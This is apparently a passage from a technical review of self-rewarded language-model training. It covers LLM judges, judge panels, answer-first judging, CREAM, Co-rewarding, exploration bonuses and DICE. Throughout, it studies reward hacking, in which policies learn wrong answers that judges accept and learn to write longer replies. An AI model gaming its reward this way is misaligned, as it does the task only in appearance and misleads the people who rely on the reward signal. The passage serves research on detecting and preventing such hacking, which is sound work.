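Better judges were harder to fool, but a judge's size predicted this poorly across model families. The table shows what share of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers each of three similarly sized judges accepted.

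| Judge | At the start | After 101–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

These judges are external anchors, but they did not prevent reward hacking, because training moved the policy towards wrong answers that the judges already accepted. An external anchor has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in whatever the trained policy writes, including errors that were rare at the start of training.

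### Do several judges protect each other?

Requiring several judges to agree may add little protection against wrong answers. Zhou tested a panel that accepted an answer from the self-trained model only if its Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. In one run, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% its strictest member accepted alone. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65%.

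Shared errors explain only part of that failure. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers in that run, or 497 instead of 581. Most of the failure came from training, which had produced wrong answers that each judge was likely to accept on its own.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. Suppose each of three judges accepts an answer with probability 0.80, and their decisions are otherwise independent. A panel that requires all three approvals then accepts the answer with probability 0.51. If training makes the answer more plausible and raises each judge's probability to 0.98, the panel's probability rises to 0.94. Majority voting has the same weakness, because any rule that counts approvals is easier to satisfy when every judge is more likely to approve.

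When Zhou used the strict panel's verdict as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The false-positive rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that took no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Even without training against them, a large panel contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They estimate that the ten carry about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

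effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / [1 + 9 · 0.21] ≈ 3.5

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could never count as more than about 4.8 independent ones.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The prompt still included the policy's answer, but the judge had to begin its response with "My answer" and a number.

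Making the verdict depend on an independent check cut the 4-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on the 128-question test from 0.719 to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted. When the rate was 0.719, the judge was already prompted to recompute the solution and to reject it when uncertain, so asking for a check had much less effect than making the verdict depend on one. The same change lowered a Llama judge's false-positive rate to 0.035.

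The matching rule works because a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge solves problems without being influenced by the policy's answer, then

f = probability that the judge's answer equals the policy's wrong answer ≤ probability that the judge is wrong.

A judge that solves 93% of problems and grades answers against its own solutions should have an average false-positive rate of around 0.07 or less. The rate can be somewhat higher if the judge's mistakes fall on questions that the policy also gets wrong. The observed rate of 0.012 is well below 0.07 because two wrong solutions often give different numbers. The rate of 0.719 under the recomputing prompt is far too high for a judge that relied on its own solution.

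In the picture example, a judge that first wrote "41" would have to reject "31", even if the steps looked sensible. Wang did not test this remedy.

Zhou concludes that the policy's answer had been influencing the judge, and that having the judge commit to its own answer first removes this influence. More room to reason may also have helped. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved each problem itself had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. A test to separate the two explanations would have to give both judges the same amount of reasoning and vary only the point at which they see the policy's answer. Having the judge answer first is useful under either explanation, but it takes more computation than a quick verdict.

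Zhou also trained with a stricter version of the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Under the ordinary self-judge, the false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89.

Even with this more reliable reward, the policy's accuracy hardly changed. Having the judge commit first improves its verdicts but doesn't give the policy a better way to solve problems. DPO can only make the better of the policy's own answers more likely. When all four answers to a question are wrong, a reliable judge rejects them all, which leaves no preference pair to learn from. The policy also still had to answer without its usual reasoning, and it did not gain the judge's ability to solve 93% of the problems with that reasoning.

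### When the judge makes the same mistake

The matching rule fails whenever the judge and the policy give the same wrong answer. Zhou's bound on inflation under this reward assumes the judge's and the policy's errors are largely independent. That assumption was reasonable in the main experiment, where the judge could work through a problem and the policy could not, but it is much less reasonable when a model judges a copy of itself under the same conditions.

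In the earlier problem, the policy answers "12" with probability 0.40 and "15" with probability 0.30, and the right answer is "15". If an identical copy serves as the judge and settles on one answer, it accepts "12" 40% of the time and "15" only 30% of the time. Each answer's expected reward is its probability under the judge, so training favours the more common wrong answer, much as it does with a majority-vote reward. If the judge changes along with the policy, the degenerate solution also returns, because a policy that always answers "0" will settle on "0" as a judge.

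Using another model as judge reduces this risk but may not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A stronger judge solves more problems, but its mistakes may be more likely to match those of a strong policy.

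A judge that cannot solve a task may also fail to recognize correct answers. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems, without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose among them, and hidden tests checked the chosen program. When the same model acted as judge, increasing the choice from one program to 16 widened the gap between its approval and the test results from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

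This small judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, and the gap with 16 programs grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Most of its solutions were wrong, so they were a poor standard for comparison. The same change reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

Having the judge answer first may also help less outside mathematics. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave ten judges that handle both images and text persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Telling the judges to answer the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%, while telling them to judge conservatively increased it by 25%. A judge that answers first can still generate reasons to accept a different answer unless a strict matching rule prevents it. This may partly explain why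 the result differs from Zhou's.

Like majority voting, matching needs final answers that a program or a judge can compare, so it does not suit open-ended requests. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

### When self-judging did improve accuracy

Some self-judged training produces better answers. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself. They later called this method reinforcement learning from self reward (RLSR). One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the best of four grading prompts, performance rose by about 20%, roughly the same gain as when a program checked the answers.

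Simonds and colleagues also trained the model to solve integrals. In one experiment, it wrote and solved its own practice problems, and its frozen copy judged the answers. It then scored 43% on a qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. They describe this as an 8% improvement over the original model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42%, which is effectively the same, because the test has only 20 problems and each is worth 5 percentage points.

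Both tasks are easier to check than to solve. To reach 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player has to search through possible combinations. To check (7 × 3) − 2, a judge only has to do one multiplication and one subtraction and confirm that the numbers were available. A judge can check an integral by differentiating the answer, which is usually much simpler than finding it. A GSM8K answer such as "31 pictures" has no such shortcut, so a judge has to solve the problem again to know whether the number is right.

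Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final answer, so the policy could not win approval with convincing but faulty reasoning, unlike in the experiments by Zhou and Wang. The policy could still reason at length before answering, and its responses grew longer as it improved. It therefore had more room to learn than Zhou's policy, which had to answer almost immediately.

On a set of simpler integrals, the frozen judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, so a right answer was about 80 percentage points more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one. After self-judged training in Zhou's main experiment, that difference was only 6 points, which means the reward contained almost no information about correctness.

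These results contradict Zhou's broadest claim, that any judge that scores an answer without first committing to its own is open to exploitation wherever the policy can make mistakes. A judge can also resist exploitation by checking answers with a method that doesn't depend on how convincing they look. In another experiment, Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a stronger Qwen-based model, whose score on the integration test rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o solved only 42% of that test, so if it had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected many correct solutions.

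The gains on integrals are harder to interpret than those on Countdown. At first, the 7-billion-parameter model often wrote correct answers in a format that the checking program could not read. Simonds and colleagues graded the final results by hand to allow for this, but they did not compare the judge's rewards with random ones, which can also improve Qwen2.5 models. The judge's false-positive rate on the simpler integrals also rose gradually during training.

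Even on Countdown, the method's success depended on the grading prompt. With three of the four prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the self-supplied reward diverged from the true score. This did not happen with the fourth, most explicit prompt. Simonds and colleagues could tell which prompt worked because a program checked every Countdown answer. The program's results were not used in the reward, but without them a developer would have had little basis for choosing that prompt.

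## Can the loop be kept stable without outside information?

Without answer keys or human ratings, developers can make self-rewarded training last longer by comparing successive versions of the model, taking labels from a copy that changes slowly, or rewarding variety in the answers. In experiments, each approach prevented or delayed some collapses. But none of them can detect when the answer the model favours is wrong.

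### Agreement between successive versions

When a model trains in rounds, each version labels the preference pairs that train the next one, so labelling errors can accumulate. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the labels when two successive versions disagree about them.

Their method ranks responses by the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. The model writes five responses to a prompt, which make ten pairs, and both the current version and the previous one rank them. The consistency rate C is the share of pairs that the two versions put in the same order, so agreement on eight of the ten gives C = 0.8. The current version's best and worst responses then form a preference pair, and training minimises

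C · (DPO loss) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with the two responses swapped)

Ordinary DPO, where C is 1, keeps widening the gap between winner and loser. With C = 0.8, training stops widening the gap once the implicit reward gives the winner an 80% chance of being the better response. With C = 0.5, training aims for no preference between the two. But Wang and colleagues average C over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same weight, and training becomes more cautious overall without singling out the doubtful pairs.

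To test it, they first trained a Llama-3 model on about 3,400 human-written examples, then ran five self-labelled rounds without further human data. The table gives average accuracy on five tests with known answers.

| Version | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human-written examples only) | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
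| 6 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding gained less than a point in its first round and then lost 12 points over the next four. The run was longer than those in the chat experiments, which lasted two or four rounds, and it shows that an early gain is weak evidence of how later rounds will go. CREAM also stopped improving after version 4, but lost only about one point.

Lower confidence alone does not explain the benefit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured C with the best fixed value they found, version 3 reached only 81.3%.

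With Llama-2, a weaker model, CREAM mainly kept accuracy from falling. By version 3, plain self-rewarding had cut average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM had raised it to 50.5%. An outside reward model, helped by the tests' own labels, raised it to 59.4%. With Llama-3, however, CREAM's third version scored slightly above the 82.1% reached by the version trained with the outside reward.

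Successive versions of a model can agree closely and still rank responses inaccurately. CREAM's second and third versions had a consistency rate of 0.92, yet the model picked the better of two responses no more than 70% of the time. A version trained on its predecessor's labels will tend to agree with them even when they are wrong.

The formula also behaves oddly when C falls below 0.5, because the swapped labels then carry more weight than the original ones. In a breakdown by round, Wang and colleagues report an average C of 0.39 for CREAM's first round and call it acceptable, although it would give the swapped labels 61% of the weight. In their main comparison, they report 0.73 for what appears to be the same step.

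### Agreement between two judges in one model

A model trained with DPO on its own grades can judge a response in two ways, by writing a verdict or through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods in Mistral-7B. The methods disagreed on which response was better in 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as they would by chance.

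The disagreement was almost as common on pairs the model had just trained on. The implicit reward usually stays close to the labels used in training, and those labels came from the previous version's written grades. The written grades must therefore have changed a great deal between versions.

Zhou and colleagues added a loss that pulls the two judges' preference probabilities together whenever at least one judge is confident. Another term rewards confident verdicts, because otherwise the judges could agree by giving every pair even odds. They ran DPO only on pairs where both judges picked the same winner. After three rounds of 4,000 prompts each, they report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

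Selecting pairs by agreement works best when the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 55% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. If training makes the judges identical without making them more accurate, they agree on every pair and are right on only 65%. The consistency loss can therefore weaken the selection it is meant to support unless it also makes the judges more accurate, as Zhou and colleagues report it does.

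### Votes from a slow copy

Majority-vote training has a similar problem at every step, because the policy that answers the questions also sets the labels. *M-GRPO* (2025) adds a second model that changes more slowly, because its parameters are a moving average of the policy's. The second model's responses help set the majority-vote label, so a sudden change in the policy has little immediate effect on the reward.

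*M-GRPO* is named after group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. *M-GRPO* reports stable rewards and consistently high validation accuracy on MATH. It describes collapse as a fall in both reward and performance, but in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward stayed high as accuracy fell. A stable reward is therefore weak evidence against the kind of collapse seen in those runs.

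Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested a slowly updated copy of the policy. For each question, the copy writes eight responses, and the most common answer among them becomes the label used to score the policy's own eight responses. A policy that starts answering "0" to everything gains nothing from it until the copy does the same.

They also tried a version without a slow copy. An outside model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote each question with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. They graded the policy's responses to the original question against its vote on the rewritten one, and vice versa. The only outside information this adds is that the two questions share an answer. A policy that gives the same answer to everything still gets the full reward.

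On MATH, training stayed stable with reworded questions but collapsed with majority voting and with each of two certainty rewards. On a version of DAPO with about 14,000 problems, training with reworded questions also collapsed, but training with the slow copy did not. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
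|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.8% | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote | 91.7% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Reworded questions | 88.0% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Slow copy | 94.0% | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Slow copy and reworded questions | 92.3% | 81.6% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| Answer key | 87.2% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that training with rewards from the slow copy led to a higher GSM8K score than training with rewards from the answer key. But the answer key led to scores 6 to 8 points higher on the three harder tests. The untrained model's low GSM8K score is probably due to trouble with the answer format, since it solved 72% of the harder MATH500 problems.

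These scores understate the effect of the collapse. The majority-vote model's scores are too high for a collapsed model, so they probably come from a checkpoint before the worst of the decline. In the training curves, label accuracy with majority voting rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while label accuracy with the slow copy rose steadily. One late response from the majority-vote model correctly worked out that the answer was 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

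The experiments include no random-reward control, so the Qwen results are weaker evidence than those from Llama-3.2-3B. After training on DAPO, Llama scored 49.8% on MATH500 with the slow copy, 42.8% with majority voting and 49.4% with the answer key.

Updating the copy also helped. When Zhang and colleagues froze it at the start, label accuracy barely changed, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% on MATH500 instead of 80.6%. However, Shafayat and colleagues found that stored votes worked about as well as live ones. Both results can be true because live votes lose their advantage once the policy starts to collapse, while a slowly updated copy can keep improving.

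The DAPO runs lasted only 300 to 330 steps, and the copy changed very slowly near the end. With the published update schedule, the original model's parameters make up about 23% of the copy after 300 steps. If the same schedule were stretched over 1,000 steps, their share would fall below 1%. A longer run would rely much more on what the policy had learned from its own labels, and might be less stable.

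### What do the theoretical guarantees guarantee?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers the best theoretical case for optimism. It proves that repeated self-rewarding can make a model confident even when one round is not enough, and that the effect of a poor start fades exponentially.

The theory uses a response's log-probability as a certainty reward. It measures the starting model's uncertainty with κ₀, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response. If p is 0.01 for every prompt, κ₀ is 100.

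After T rounds with N response pairs each, consider the share of prompts on which the model gives its most likely response a probability of at most 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

[1 / (γδ√N)] · [1/√q + √κ₀ / (1 + √(Nq))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here q is the lowest probability that any version gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one. The last term contains the direct effect of the starting model and shrinks with every round. More response pairs per round also lower the bound.

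The proof requires q and γ to stay above zero in every round and assumes that the model can represent the best policy for each round's objective. The paper defends these assumptions as standard, but q and γ depend on how training unfolds, so a developer cannot check them in advance.

More rounds also improve the bound less than the exponential term suggests. Because q covers the starting model too, κ₀ is at most 1/q. The fading term therefore can't exceed the one that remains, and the bound never falls below half its first-round value. For example, suppose q = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and N = 10,000. In the first round, both terms in the second bracket equal 10. By the third, the fading term has dropped to 0.9, so their sum has gone from 20 to 10.9.

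The guarantee also does not ensure that responses are correct. In the paper, the "optimal" response is simply the one the model gives the highest probability. A policy that answers "0" to every question with complete confidence satisfies the guarantee perfectly. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the starting model's most likely responses are usually right.

### How much variety prevents collapse?

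Confident training also removes less common answers that may be right. Developers can counter this with exploration, meaning any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such a term must be.

Their preprint starts with one problem, n possible answers and a tabular policy. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. A smoothing term of strength c pulls every answer's probability towards 1/n. The log-odds of answer i, up to a shared constant, change at the rate

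pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the answer's probability and S is the chance that two samples agree. The first part strengthens popular answers, and the second part weakens them.

Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two parts cancel when

c = [n / (n − 1)] · M(1 − M)

The right-hand side equals 1/n when all answers are equally likely, and it reaches its maximum of n / (4(n − 1)) when M is one half. These two values, which are 0.10 and 0.28 with ten possible answers, separate three regimes.

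| Strength of smoothing, n = 10 | Where training can settle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer dominates |
| Between 0.10 and 0.28 | One answer dominates or all are equally likely, depending on the start |
| Above 0.28 | All answers are equally likely |

In the middle regime, the outcome depends on where M starts. With c = 0.20, the two parts cancel at M = 0.24 and M = 0.76. A leading answer that starts below 0.24 falls back to 0.10, and one that starts above 0.24 moves to 0.76. To keep an answer that starts at 0.40 from taking over, c must be above about 0.27. Smoothing can therefore be weaker if it begins while M is still low.

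Above a KL coefficient of 0.28, the policy gives each of the ten answers a probability of 0.10, so it avoids collapse but guesses at random. The thresholds are higher for a majority-vote reward with 16 samples, at about 0.36 and 0.77. By Hwang and Hwang's rough comparison, the KL coefficient of 0.001 in *TTRL* is far too small to prevent collapse. Raising the sampling temperature, another common suggestion, changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does.

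### Where the bonus enters the calculation

A bonus for rare answers can keep some variety without making every answer equally likely. If k of the G samples in a group give the same answer, each of those k receives a bonus of b · ln(G/k), where b sets the strength.

How strong the bonus must be depends on when the training program adds it. GRPO first subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight samples give the majority answer and one gives a different answer. The majority earns 1 and the other sample earns 0. The rare answer's bonus exceeds the common answer's by b · ln 7, so it overcomes the gap of 1 when

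b > 1 / ln 7 ≈ 0.51

If the program adds the bonus before normalisation, it divides both the reward and the bonus by the same number, and the threshold stays at 0.51. If it adds the bonus afterwards, it divides only the reward. The standard deviation of seven ones and one zero is about 0.33, so dividing by it raises the gap from 1 to about 3.02, and the bonus must exceed 3.02 / ln 7, or about 1.55. A policy that has not yet collapsed needs slightly less, about 1.38 for free-form answers.

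Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500. They used the true answers to choose problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Each run lasted 200 steps and used eight samples per vote. A problem counted as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples.

Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems collapsed. Adding a bonus of b = 0.6 before normalisation reduced this to at most 2%, but adding the same bonus after normalisation made almost no difference, with 62% to 77% collapsing. When Hwang and Hwang varied the bonus strength, the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 before normalisation and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, close to their predictions.

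The bonus also preserved more correct answers. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. But the bonus prevented most of the improvement in single-sample accuracy as well as the collapse. That accuracy started at 35.4% and rose to 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. The model without the bonus nearly reached 50%, the accuracy that complete sharpening would give when half of the model's initial favourite answers are right.

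Hwang and Hwang ran a small test on one model and did not compare the bonus with other methods of preventing collapse. Still, the close match between predicted and measured thresholds is good evidence that the position of the bonus matters.

### Can a wrong majority become right?

Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their single-problem model, smoothing towards equal probabilities, an entropy bonus and a bonus for rare answers all leave the ranking of answers unchanged. These methods can keep a correct answer among the samples, but they do not make it the most probable answer if it wasn't already.

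The reason is that these methods treat all answers alike. In the earlier example, the wrong answer "12" has a probability of 0.40, and the right answer "15" has 0.30. To overtake "12", "15" would first have to reach the same probability. Both answers would then receive the same update, so they would stay equal. A stronger bonus can narrow the gap, but it cannot put "15" ahead.

In real training, chance variation in the votes and shared parameters can break this rule. In a multiple-choice experiment by Hwang and Hwang, the leading letter changed on some collapsed questions. Such changes can correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one, and the exploration term does not make either outcome more likely.

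A slow copy has a similar limit because it starts with the policy's own preferences, so it also selects "12". CREAM would accept a wrong preference label if both versions of the model ranked the responses the same way. Even a judge that solves the problem before grading the response can repeat the policy's mistake.

Reworded questions are a partial exception. If the model's most common answer to a reworded question is correct, using that answer as the label for the original question can correct the model's answer there. This method can also spread an error from a wording the model gets wrong to one it gets right, so it helps only if the model is right more often on the wording that sets the label.

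Variety is more useful when something outside the policy can choose among the answers. Hwang and Hwang used a separately trained reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, to choose one of 32 samples for each problem. The chosen answers were right on 56.9% of problems for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. Both kinds of self-rewarded training therefore made the results worse when an outside selector was available.

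## Does a fixed set of human preference data stop the hacking?

A fixed set of human preference pairs can correct some of a model's mistakes during self-rewarded training, but experiments have not shown that it stops reward hacking. In one test, researchers mixed old preference pairs into each round of self-labelled training. This helped slightly over two rounds, but the model's results still fell sharply in the third.

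The fixed data is meant to counteract drift. When a model supplies its own reward, each update also changes the reward, so nothing counters a gradual shift towards longer replies or a favourite answer. Human judgments collected before training stay the same as the policy changes. If people preferred a short, accurate reply to a long, vague one, that pair still pushes the policy towards the short reply in the tenth round. Slow copies and bonuses for variety cannot do this, because they contain no information about which answer is better.

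### Where the human data enter

Developers can use human preference data to prepare a model before self-rewarded training, mix the data into every round, or set it aside as a test.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, used human data only at the start. They trained a small model, TinyLlama, to judge pairs of replies, then froze a copy as the judge while the policy continued to learn. Yuan and colleagues also used human data before self-graded training, but their judge kept changing with the policy. On a set of conversations about being helpful, Zhai and Zhang's judge agreed with people on 45% of pairs before it saw any human comparisons, 57% after training on 2% of the data (1,525 comparisons), and 70% after training on all of it.

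The weaker judge was almost as good a source of reward. An outside reward model gave the final policy an average score of 0.955 when the judge was trained on 2% of the data and 0.958 when it was trained on all of it. Both scores were higher than the 0.919 for a model trained only to imitate the preferred replies. But Zhai and colleagues noticed that their frozen judge favoured longer replies, and their policy's replies grew longer.

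Developers can use human judgments kept for testing to detect reward hacking and decide when to stop training, as Shafayat and colleagues did with a small labelled sample, but these judgments can't prevent the hacking.

A small test set gives weak evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automatic loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and other commercial work. In the largest collection of cases, the rewriting raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain was two cases. The smaller collections had only four to eight held-out cases, so one case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

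### How DICE mixes old and new pairs

Chen and colleagues tested the remaining option, mixing, in their DICE method. They started with two models that had already been through DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3. Each round of DICE has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The training program scores each response by its implicit reward, minus a penalty for length.
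3. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a new preference pair.
4. DPO trains the next version on a mixture of old and new pairs, in which the old pairs make up a share γ.

The score in the second step is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − α · (length of y in characters)

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the version before it. A search program picks the α that makes the winning and losing responses as close as possible in average length. For Zephyr, it settled on 0.023, so every 100 extra characters cost a response 2.3 points. With the penalty, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers, instead of more than 1,000 longer.

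The parameter γ is the fraction of training pairs that are old, and the model labels the rest itself. Each round used 9,600 pairs, so γ = 0.5 means 4,800 of each kind.

The old pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that the two models had already trained on. Chen and colleagues call it human preference data, but the UltraFeedback paper's title describes the labels as "scaled AI feedback". The pairs still count as an external anchor, since their labels come from outside the policy and do not change, but DICE did not test whether human judgments prevent hacking.

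### What the old pairs added

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for different values of γ. Before DICE, Zephyr scored 12.7% and Llama-3 scored 18.2%.

| Share of old pairs (γ) | Zephyr | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | not tested | 27.6% |
| 0.25 | 17.9% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 20.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 22.5% |

The best mixture of old and self-labelled pairs beat self-labelled pairs alone by 1.8 points for Zephyr and 0.6 points for Llama-3. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3 scored 39.1% either way, and the two Zephyr scores were within each other's margins of error.

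The Zephyr column also seems to combine results from different rounds. Its score for γ = 0 matches a score that the paper lists elsewhere with first-round results, while its score for γ = 0.5 comes from the second round. In the first round, the half-and-half mixture scored 19.0%, only about 0.15 points more than self-labelled pairs alone.

Old pairs did not stop the policy from writing longer replies, the only kind of reward hacking this experiment measured directly. Without the length penalty, Zephyr's replies averaged 2,570 characters when it trained only on its own labels and 2,600 when half the pairs were old. The length penalty cut these averages to 2,109 and 1,848. A fixed dataset can only discourage habits that its labels penalize, and UltraFeedback's winning and losing responses have almost the same average length, so the old pairs probably gave the policy little reason to be brief.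 They did help in other ways, raising the length-corrected win rate without the penalty from 13.3% to 15.9%.

Mixing in old pairs also did not make the method stable. In a third round, Zephyr's win rate fell from 20.7% to 14.0%, and Llama-3's from 27.6% to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline. They did not run a third round without old pairs, so mixing may still have reduced the decline.

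Using a much larger share of old pairs does not solve the problem either. When Zephyr trained for a second round on old pairs alone, with the reference policy updated, its score dropped from 13.4% to 4.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest the model overfitted to stale data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise found that repeated DPO rounds on one fixed dataset gave worse results than rounds with improved responses. A policy needs comparisons between responses like the ones it currently writes, and fewer of the old pairs provide them as training goes on.

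### How large must the human share be?

A hypothetical calculation shows why the way a model labels its own pairs matters as much as γ. Suppose that people prefer reply A to reply B 20% of the time, but the model favours A. In each round, people supply a share γ of the labels and the model supplies the rest. The model then learns to prefer A with a probability equal to the share of all labels that favour A.

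If the model labels every such pair in favour of A, the share of labels for A is

(1 − γ) · 1 + γ · 0.2 = 1 − 0.8γ

This stays above one half until γ exceeds 0.625. With a smaller human share, the model still favours A and labels every pair for A again in the next round. Even if people always preferred B, their labels would have to make up more than half of the data to prevent this.

The result changes if the model labels pairs in proportion to its own belief. If it prefers A with probability q, then after one round

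q_new = (1 − γ) · q + γ · 0.2

Each round multiplies the distance between q and 0.20 by 1 − γ. Any γ above zero therefore eventually brings q to the human figure, though a small γ takes many rounds. In the table, q starts at 0.90.

| Human share (γ) | All-or-nothing labels, final value | Proportional labels, after 3 rounds | Proportional labels, after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
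| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In the last row, all-or-nothing labels push the preference for A below the human figure of 0.2. The first round lowers the preference to 0.44, so the model switches to labelling every pair for B. After that, the only labels for A are the ones from people, which make up 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14 of the total.

DICE uses all-or-nothing labels, because the highest-scoring response always wins its pair. Its best mixtures used γ values of 0.5 and 0.1, both below 0.625. If the calculation is a fair guide, the old pairs could correct preferences that the model applied inconsistently, but not a wrong preference that it applied to every pair.

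Proportional labels are practical. Zhai and colleagues labeled each reply with the probability their judge gave it, and found that this worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. But they did not mix in human preference pairs during training, so their experiment does not test whether a small share of human pairs gradually corrects the model.

The calculation also assumes that the human data include the kind of pair in question. If the policy starts producing text unlike any in the human pairs, the human share for that kind of text is effectively zero, whatever γ is for the whole dataset.

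### Does keeping real data prevent drift?

Research on models trained on other models' output offers some support for keeping the original data. When each generation trains only on text from the previous one, errors can build up until the output becomes useless or loses its variety, which researchers call model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not happen when each generation's output is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

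A model that estimates a single average shows how this works. Suppose that random sampling gives the first estimate an error variance of V. If every later model uses only new samples from the model before it, each round adds another V, and the variance reaches 100V after 100 rounds. If each model instead pools all the samples so far, the newest batch has less and less influence. The variance after n rounds is then

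V · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never reaches 1.65V.

Self-rewarded training differs because the model also selects which of its responses to learn from. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but always favouring longer responses pushes the model towards longer replies in every round.

If new data replace the old, the total shift after 100 rounds is 99b. If all the data accumulate, it is only about 4.2b, but it keeps growing slowly without limit, because the real data become an ever smaller part of the whole. If the real data always make up a share γ of the training set, the shift levels off at

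b · (1 − γ) / γ

which is 9b for γ = 0.1 and b for γ = 0.5. To put a limit on drift, developers would therefore have to keep the share of real data constant, as DICE does. The limit may still be too high to be useful.

The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* sampled new data from the previous model without this kind of selection, so they don't answer the question for self-rewarded training. The paper suggests studying human filtering of generated data in future work.

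### When the policy writes something new

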